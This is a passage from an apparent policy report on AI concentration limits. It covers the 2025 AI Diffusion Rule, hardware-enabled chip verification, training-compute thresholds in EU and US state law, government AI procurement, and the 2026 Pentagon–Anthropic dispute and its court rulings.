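The exception for failing banks became more relevant to AI in the autumn of 2026. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the Nasdaq share index fell 10 percent in the week to 20 November, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and that its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned in a scandal, explains part of the fall, but investors were also worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centres. Most American hyperscalers were spending more cash than they brought in and borrowing to cover the difference.

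In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, warns that a bust like those that followed the railway booms could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. First Republic is a small example of this from banking, although banking, unlike AI, had a size limit for the regulator to set aside.

But the buyers might be different companies. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares the AI boom to the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, and suggests that a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. Croucher thinks AI could thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. The hyperscalers' shortage of cash also makes a buying spree less certain.

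Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is more pessimistic. It argues that this boom lacks the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier ones widely, whether the hyperscalers stay profitable or the industry consolidates after a bust. Downloadable models offer some hope, it argues, because others could keep building on them if the original developers failed.

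Both outcomes could happen in the same crash. An infrastructure fund can own a data centre and collect rent, but it has little use for a failed developer's research staff or unreleased models, which would be worth most to another AI company. The data centres would also need tenants, most likely the companies that survived. If a limit counted only ownership, measured concentration could fall while the use of computing power became more concentrated.

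An AI limit with the banks' exception would also tend to favour the largest buyer. Suppose a failing developer attracts a bid of $10 billion from a company already above the limit and $8 billion from one well below it. Selling to the highest bidder would strengthen the company that the limit was meant to restrain. This is harder to justify than in banking, because an AI developer has no insured depositors and its failure wouldn't normally set off a run on other developers. Hospitals or ministries that relied on its models would still need them, but a temporary administrator could keep them running.

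Ordinary US merger law offers a better model. A company that wants to buy a failing competitor has to show that the competitor can't pay its debts or reorganise in bankruptcy, and that it looked in good faith for a buyer that would pose less danger to competition. An alternative offer counts as reasonable if it exceeds the assets' liquidation value. Under this test, the $8 billion bid would win if the developer's assets had a liquidation value of $5 billion. Keeping the limit in force during the crisis would cost creditors $2 billion compared with the higher bid.

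A cloud company may supply most of an AI developer's computing power and much of its money. By raising prices or declining to invest again, it could help push the developer into failure and then apply to buy it. JPMorgan, by contrast, didn't supply the deposits that First Republic needed each day, apart from its share of a $30 billion rescue by large banks. A limit could guard against this risk in AI by denying the exception to any company that had supplied or financed the failing developer within the previous two years, unless no other buyer came forward.

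## The 2025 US rule that capped shares of AI computing power by country

Unlike the bank and cable rules, which limited how much of a market one company could gain, the US export rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule limited how much of its own AI computing power a company could place in one country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before the compliance date, so no company ever had to follow the limits.

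### The percentages and the fixed allowances

BIS divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy advanced chips almost freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The existing near-ban on sales to them continued. Most countries were in the middle tier.

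A company based in a top-tier country could apply for "universal" approval, which let it build data centres across the top and middle tiers without a licence for each shipment. In return it had to keep within limits on where its computing power was. For a US company with 1 million H100-equivalents, they work out as follows:

| Location | Limit | Chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
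| All countries outside the top tier | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the top tier | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

The company would have to build in at least four countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips outside the top tier, because three could hold only 210,000 between them. The limits were shares of the company's total, so adding chips at home let it place more abroad. If it wanted 100,000 chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead of 70,000, it would need about 1.43 million in total, including nearly 400,000 more outside the UAE.

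Buyers in the middle tier without special approval shared a fixed national allowance, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country through 2027. A government could double its country's allowance by giving the United States security assurances. Once a country had used up its allowance, BIS would refuse further licences. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count toward the allowance, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

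Companies based in middle-tier countries could apply for "national" approval, which gave each company a separate allowance in every country where it was approved. The rule raised this allowance from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027, slightly more than the Colossus 1 data centre has.

BIS said it estimated how many chips a developer would need to train the most advanced models, then set the allowances for nationally approved companies about 12 months behind that. This is a rare example of an agency deriving a computing limit from a desired lead in capability. BIS gave no calculation for the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits. It didn't have to consult the public first, because US law exempts export controls from that requirement.

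### Counting the chips

The rule measured computing power by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is nearly 16,000. A company's computing power was the sum of the scores of the advanced chips it owned. Chips below a set performance level didn't count.

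The limits, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, treated a company, its parents and all its subsidiaries as one owner. This closed a loophole, but the totals left out rented chips, which BIS dealt with separately. If one company owned the chips in an approved data centre and another operated them, both needed approval. An approved owner also needed permission before renting out chips to train the most advanced models for a customer based outside the top tier.

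Every February and August, approved companies had to report their chips facility by facility, including any they had lost, broken or resold. They had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit them. A universally approved company also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. A company that broke the rules could lose its approval or be refused more chips.

The Diffusion Rule gave a company near a foreign limit a reason to overstate how many chips it had in the United States, because a larger total raised every foreign limit. A cap on total ownership would instead give a company near the limit a reason to hide chips. An auditor checking reports under the Diffusion Rule would have had to confirm that the chips reported in the United States existed, as well as look for undeclared chips abroad.

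### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) quotes Oracle calling it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but the compliance costs were real. Approved data centres needed round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, windowless server rooms, and a yearly security certificate from an outside assessor. Large cloud companies could spread those costs over many customers more easily than small ones.

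The tiers also offended friendly governments. The middle tier included India and 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, and the top tier included only 10 of the European Union's 27 countries. Companies argued that countries facing limits would buy from China instead. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet export advanced chips in large numbers, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. That was a good answer in January 2025, but it would hold only while Chinese factories stayed behind, and the rule gave other countries a reason to help them catch up.

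BIS acknowledged the problem of evasion, citing reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Buyers could also have exploited the exemption for small orders, because it applied per buyer per year. Thirty separate buyers ordering 1,700 chips each could bring in 51,000, about as much as a country's whole allowance through 2027. Buyers had to certify their totals and couldn't use distributors, but these requirements would have helped only if BIS could tell real companies from fronts.

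Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead.

### How a press release suspended the rule

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations, and it promised a replacement, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

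The rule remained law for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce had only started to repeal the rule, and that the decision not to enforce the limits itself counted as a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Congress could then have voted to overturn that decision. But by the time GAO reached this conclusion, companies had been planning without the limits for a year.

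The Diffusion Rule had few formal waivers, and none of them mattered as much as the government's ability to stop enforcing it. The department that would have enforced the rule could quickly set it aside, and the rule had none of the Digital Markets Act's safeguards against an open-ended suspension.

Suspending the whole rule also caused confusion about older controls. Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether it still applied, but BIS did not confirm that it did until it issued guidance at the end of May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

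### What has replaced it

The promised replacement was slow to arrive. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026 a new rule finally repealed most of the old one, including the percentage limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main controls that took effect the same day:

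- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one.
- **Diversion.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt, though the exporter has to report them.

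The first control covers rented computing power better than the old rule's ownership totals did, because it counts the computing power a customer receives. But neither control limits how much computing power a company or country may accumulate. Under the Diffusion Rule, a US company with 1 million H100-equivalents could have placed at most 70,000 in Malaysia. Under the new rule, it can place any number there, provided Chinese customers don't use too many of them.

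The new rule is also unusual in who wrote it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is part of the White House, wrote the rule. A company that wants the threshold changed may therefore do better to lobby the White House than the agency that issues the licences.

Elsewhere, individual deals have replaced general limits. Under an agreement with the UAE, BIS is approving that country's government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without licences. China, which the Diffusion Rule would have kept in the bottom tier, now has a percentage limit. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences for Chinese buyers of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case (BIS, 2026). One condition is that shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the shipments to US customers.

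### Whose concentration the limits reduced

The Diffusion Rule would have spread computing power thinly among countries outside the top tier and kept most of the rest in the United States. If all five hyperscalers, which together have 14.2 million H100-equivalents, had obtained universal approval, no country outside the top tier could have hosted more than about 1 million of their chips, or 5 percent of the world total. The companies would have had to keep at least 7.1 million in the United States, or more than 35 percent of the world total.

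The rule could therefore serve as a firebreak against a Gulf monarchy gaining control of a large part of the world's AI capacity, but it favored concentration under the US government because it kept chips under American ownership and within reach of American police and courts. The Carnegie Endowment points out that most AI computing power was already in the United States. The 50 percent minimum would thus have done little at first, but it would have stopped companies from moving most of their capacity abroad later.

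The limits had no direct effect on concentration among companies. A company that doubled in size could double its chips in every country, and it could buy all its competitors and still comply. The fixed allowances favoured the largest companies over local ones. With 5 million H100-equivalents, Google could have installed 350,000 in India, seven times the basic allowance that Indian buyers without special approval had to share. An Indian company with national approval could have come close to Google's figure, but only by 2027.

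This doesn't mean the rule failed by its own standards, because BIS's stated aims were to keep advanced AI out of hostile hands and preserve American leadership. But a limit written by one country will almost always exempt that country. If the aim is to stop any state from gaining overwhelming AI capability, the limit has to bind the leading state too, which probably requires a treaty. Rival governments would then need a way to check compliance that doesn't depend on reports to the US Commerce Department.

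### Checking a cap with hardware in the chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose a way to verify that AI chips follow agreed rules. Each chip would come with a second processor that monitors the chip's activity and checks it against the rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. Governments could inspect the design beforehand, and the processor could then prove that the chip was following the rules without revealing a developer's data or models.

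Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of agreement. In one, the hardware only supplies evidence, and governments decide what to do about a violation. In the other, the chips enforce the rules themselves, and the parties change the rules by issuing cryptographically signed updates. Suppose two countries agree to use no more than 5 million H100-equivalents each, and one tries to run 6 million. The other country could discover this under the first kind of agreement, while under the second the extra million would not work.

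This approach has a gap because chips already in use lack the hardware. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year and all new chips had the hardware from a certain date, old chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But a ninth of a very large stock could still be enough for a secret project, so an agreement would have to require that old chips be registered or retired.

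A more serious worry is that anyone who controlled the signing keys could switch off or restrict AI chips around the world, which would be a greater concentration of power than any company has today. Aarne and Petrie discuss safeguards against this kind of abuse. Requiring several rival governments to sign each update would help, though it would also let any of them block one the others considered urgent.

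Aarne and Petrie list a balance of power among the possible uses of their hardware, but they have doubts about using it to equalise countries' capabilities. One difficulty is that equal computing power doesn't produce equal capability. If two countries each have 5 million H100-equivalents, but one has algorithms that need half as much computing power for the same result, that country effectively has twice as much, and this advantage is far harder to measure from the chips than the number of operations they perform.

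The leading country would also have little reason to agree. At the end of 2025, parity in computing power would have required Chinese companies to expand about fourteenfold or American ones to give up most of their lead. Aarne and Petrie argue that a broad agreement could be stable if governments feared a catastrophe enough. That fear might persuade the leading country to accept limits on dangerous uses of AI, but it seems much less likely to persuade it to accept equality, unless its lead was already disappearing.

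## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The AI laws of the European Union and California count the arithmetic operations used to train a single model, whereas the Diffusion Rule counted the chips a company owned. This quantity, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its law adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

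Crossing either threshold brings safety duties. Neither law stops a developer from training a model a thousand times larger.

### What the laws require

| Law | Training compute | Extra test for the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ FLOP | none | duties in force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | above 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
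| New York, RAISE Act | above 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | above 10²⁶ | a revenue test | enacted in mid-2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | above 10²⁶ | revenue and AI spending | bill in a House committee |

Under the EU law, a developer above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The Digital Markets Act has a similar structure.

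California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, including its affiliates', is above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, such a developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law therefore applies to unreleased models, which the Digital Markets Act's user counts don't cover. But only officials see these summaries, because they are exempt from the state's public records law.

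New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that applied only if training also cost more than $100 million (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The governor signed it in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois followed with a law based on California's and New York's (KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026)), but also required independent audits.

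Congress has not overridden any of these laws, though several members want it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals would replace the state laws with federal rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft from June 2026 that would suspend state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which the draft's two sponsors introduced in July, would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

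### Why legislators chose training compute

A regulator would ideally measure what a model can do, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers do know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list several other advantages of using compute as the measure. Nobody can train a model without it, outsiders can check the total afterwards, and more compute generally produces a more capable model. Compute is also so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

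The total depends on four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed. If a developer runs 10,000 of them for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,590,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

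This is just above the EU threshold. The same month of training on 100,000 chips would just exceed California's. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the smaller run would cost about $14 million and the larger one $144 million.

Utilisation is the hardest part for an outsider to check. At 30 percent instead of 40, the smaller run comes to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below the EU threshold. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates would need the developer's logs to settle a close case.

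Under New York's abandoned cost test, whether a model counted would also have depended on the rental price. If that price fell from $2 to $1.35, the larger run would cost $97 million, and the model would no longer have counted.

The leading developers can now pass either threshold easily. The 100,000 chips in the example amount to about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five US developers in Epoch AI's estimates, had six times as many. If each had used all its chips, SpaceXAI could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in five days and OpenAI in under two.

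Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025, and the number has almost certainly grown since. Fewer models will have passed 10²⁶. Current totals for both thresholds are uncertain because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

### How the measure ages

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. More developers cross it as chips become cheaper, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same capability, so a model that would once have crossed the threshold can stay below it.

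President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the first training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then three years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would still be above the EU threshold but far below California's.

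Someone therefore has to keep revising the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do so unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them. The federal bill would give the job to a new official at the Commerce Department, who could raise the thresholds by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Being able to raise them would help with cheaper chips but not with better algorithms.

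Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model gains some of the larger model's abilities without most of its training compute. New York's original bill, in the text published by the New York State Senate, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. California's definition has no such clause.

California counts the compute used for later modifications, but apparently only towards the developer that makes them. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another downloads it and uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it further. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, which is over the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so on a natural reading neither company qualifies.

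Other improvements happen after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call them "non-model gains" because the underlying model stays the same. One source is extra compute at run time, which lets the model reason for longer or try several answers. A small model from the Chinese company Alibaba used such a technique to perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

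Tools and surrounding software are another source of capability. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Such software takes skill to build but costs little compared with training a frontier model, and others can copy it once they know how it works.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate models. But they argue for adding rules for the systems built on models, the companies that provide them and the clouds that run them, not for abolishing model-based rules. Their benchmark examples show that two models on opposite sides of a threshold can be equally good at a task, which makes a legal line between those models hard to defend on grounds of capability. The examples don't show that small models can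 catch up on every task.

### What 166 experts thought

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements on thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, and 166 took part. Respondents could skip any statement.

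They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also wanted different types of threshold for different purposes (1.13). Some might depend on what a model can do, and others on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). None of the laws in the table has such a panel set thresholds, although California's annual review must consider the views of academics, industry and others.

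Training compute divided survey respondents more than anything else they were asked about. The statement that some thresholds should depend on it received an average score of only 0.28. Respondents agreed much more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptably risky (1.20). They moderately supported using it to pick out systems for closer examination (0.68), which is roughly how the EU and California use it.

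On that last question, using compute to select systems for scrutiny, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 and the others averaged 0.79. The private-sector group was small, probably about 25 people, and many of them may work for companies that would face the scrutiny. They may also know better than most how easily a developer can get around the measure.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether governments should use thresholds at all, because its questions assumed that they would, as the researchers acknowledge. Some respondents raised doubts unprompted. Support for expressing thresholds as numbers or ranges was only moderate (0.62), and almost a third of respondents were neutral. A concentration limit depends on having a number, so this result matters more for it than the enthusiasm for thresholds in general.

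### Whether compliance costs entrench the largest firms

Much of the cost of meeting safety duties doesn't grow with the size of the company. If writing a framework, assessing risks and filing reports cost $5 million a year, a developer earning $500 million would spend 1 percent of its revenue on them, while one earning $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the new work may fall mostly on companies trying to catch up with them. New York also charges large developers a fee to fund oversight, according to BillTrack50.

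Large companies have supported compute thresholds too. Pistillo and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed one as a starting point for governing superintelligence, while Microsoft suggested it might be the best available option. Both companies may have been sincerely worried about dangerous models, but established companies can also benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers.

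The revenue tests are meant to answer this objection. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has to give California only the short report and the incident notices, and it can include the report in documentation it would publish anyway. At the prices assumed above, the start-up would have spent about $144 million on computing power for that model. Even the full $5 million would add only 3.5 percent to that bill, so the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than these laws do.

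This reply holds for the present laws, but it would weaken if they required more of developers. Three states and the EU already have separate rules, and a large legal department can handle four sets of paperwork more easily than a small one. A single federal law would reduce that burden, which is the best competition argument for overriding state laws, but it would also leave fewer independent authorities overseeing developers.

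Revenue has a drawback as a test because it can miss a well-funded developer that sells nothing. A company with $5 billion from investors and no customers would stay in California's lower tier, however capable its model. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by counting spending on AI as well:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.
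- A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Only the very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess their safety measures. Both of the bill's tiers require revenue as well as spending, so the company with no customers would still fall outside them.

### A large model and a powerful company

The existing compute thresholds are a poor basis for a concentration limit because they measure one model at a time. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²⁶, without crossing California's threshold. The thresholds also leave out the compute a company uses to run its models. A million H100s running models for a year at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.26 × 10²⁸ operations, or 126 times California's threshold.

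The laws also address different harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. A company that slowly made itself indispensable to the government would not cause such an incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it largely leaves out a government that concentrates AI capability in its own hands.

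The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a firebreak because it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. These safeguards matter, but if two developers were only a few months apart, a 90-day suspension could decide which of them led. An official who used the power selectively could create the lead that a concentration limit is meant to prevent.

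A limit on concentration could still reuse parts of these laws. California already adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and a regulator could do the same for their compute, including what they use to run models. Dividing the annual total by the world's would give the developer's share, which could be capped like the shares of computing power in earlier sections. SB 53 also set in motion CalCompute, a plan for a publicly owned computing cluster, which would instead give others more capacity.

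Even a complete count of compute would miss what Goemans and colleagues call "asset gain", the added capability a model has when its user combines it with something others can't get, such as classified data on software flaws. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Outsiders can't test governments' secret data, so how much governments could gain from it is unknown. But a government could buy the same model as everyone else, add its secret data, and gain abilities that the developer never saw in testing.

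## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can set conditions without passing a law or proving that a company did anything wrong. The invented rule in the first section relied on such conditions to restrain companies that grew past its threshold without acquiring other companies.

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer against Anthropic. The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's models, not how large the company was. But it illustrates how much pressure a government can apply as a customer, and what happens when it does so without a limit set in advance.

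### How purchasing could enforce a limit

An agency can cap the share of its AI work that goes to any one supplier, or it can require a minimum number of suppliers. A cap is stricter. If no supplier may do more than 40 percent of the work, the agency needs at least three, because two could do only 80 percent. A minimum of three suppliers without a cap would let the agency give 98 percent of the work to one company and 1 percent each to two others, for an HHI of 9,606.

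The terms of a tender can also make a supplier's large share less dangerous by making it easier for the agency to leave. Portability terms let the agency take its data and customised models to another supplier in a usable format. Audit terms let the agency or an outside examiner test the system and inspect its records. Exit terms require the supplier to keep the service running for a fixed period after the contract ends and to help move the work.

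Concentration limits can fail if the agency counts the wrong companies. Suppose an agency splits its AI work equally among three developers. The HHI of its purchases is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333, the lowest possible with three suppliers, and the agency complies with a 40 percent cap. But if all three developers run their models for the agency on the same cloud, one cloud provider handles all the work, and the HHI counted by cloud provider is 10,000. An outage at that provider would stop all of the agency's AI work, and a price increase there could make the agency pay more under all three contracts.

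If one developer moved to a second cloud, the cloud index would fall to about 5,556, but the first cloud would still carry two-thirds of the work. A 40 percent cap on each cloud's share would require three clouds, which may be more than a small agency can manage. A less demanding rule would require each developer to have a second cloud ready and prove it by running the agency's work there for a week every year. The index would barely change, because it measures where the work runs, not how quickly it could move, but the agency would depend much less on the first cloud. The first few tests would probably go badly, given the lock-in that the European Commission found at AWS and Azure.

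The agency also has to decide whether suppliers with a shared investor, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, count as independent.

### American rules on buying AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which sets rules for how agencies buy AI. The rules cover contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025, and agencies had 270 days to update their procedures. Contracts must protect the agency against lock-in, for example through portable data and models and transparent prices. Suppliers may not train publicly available models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. The budget office also told agencies to favour American AI.

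M-25-22 sets deadlines but doesn't cap any supplier's share or require a minimum number of suppliers. It also exempts AI used in national security systems, where dependence on one supplier could do the most damage.

A Senate bill would have gone further for the military. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. It would have covered cloud companies, data-infrastructure companies and AI developers whose Pentagon contracts totaled at least $50 million in any of the previous five financial years. The Pentagon would have had to award contracts competitively, keep exclusive rights to government data and prioritize technology that works across several clouds. The bill expired a month later, when that Congress ended.

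The $50 million threshold would have triggered duties without capping anyone's share. It also counted a company's own contracts with the Pentagon, so it might have missed a developer whose model reached the military through another contractor's software, as Anthropic's did.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what happened next with Anthropic, based mostly on undisputed facts.

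Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version for national security work, on terms looser than the commercial ones. The Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security problem at the time. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

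In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

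Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from other agencies and from the military's partners. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

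### The government's measures and the court rulings

The government took four measures within a week, and they differed greatly in how far they reached.

| Measure | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even outside military work | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
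| Designation under a 2010 defence law (§ 3252) | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement law (§ 4713) | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for the Pentagon | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Both laws let officials exclude a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

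Because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Later that month, Lin suspended the measures challenged in the San Francisco court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law requires the Pentagon to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which ones it had considered. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

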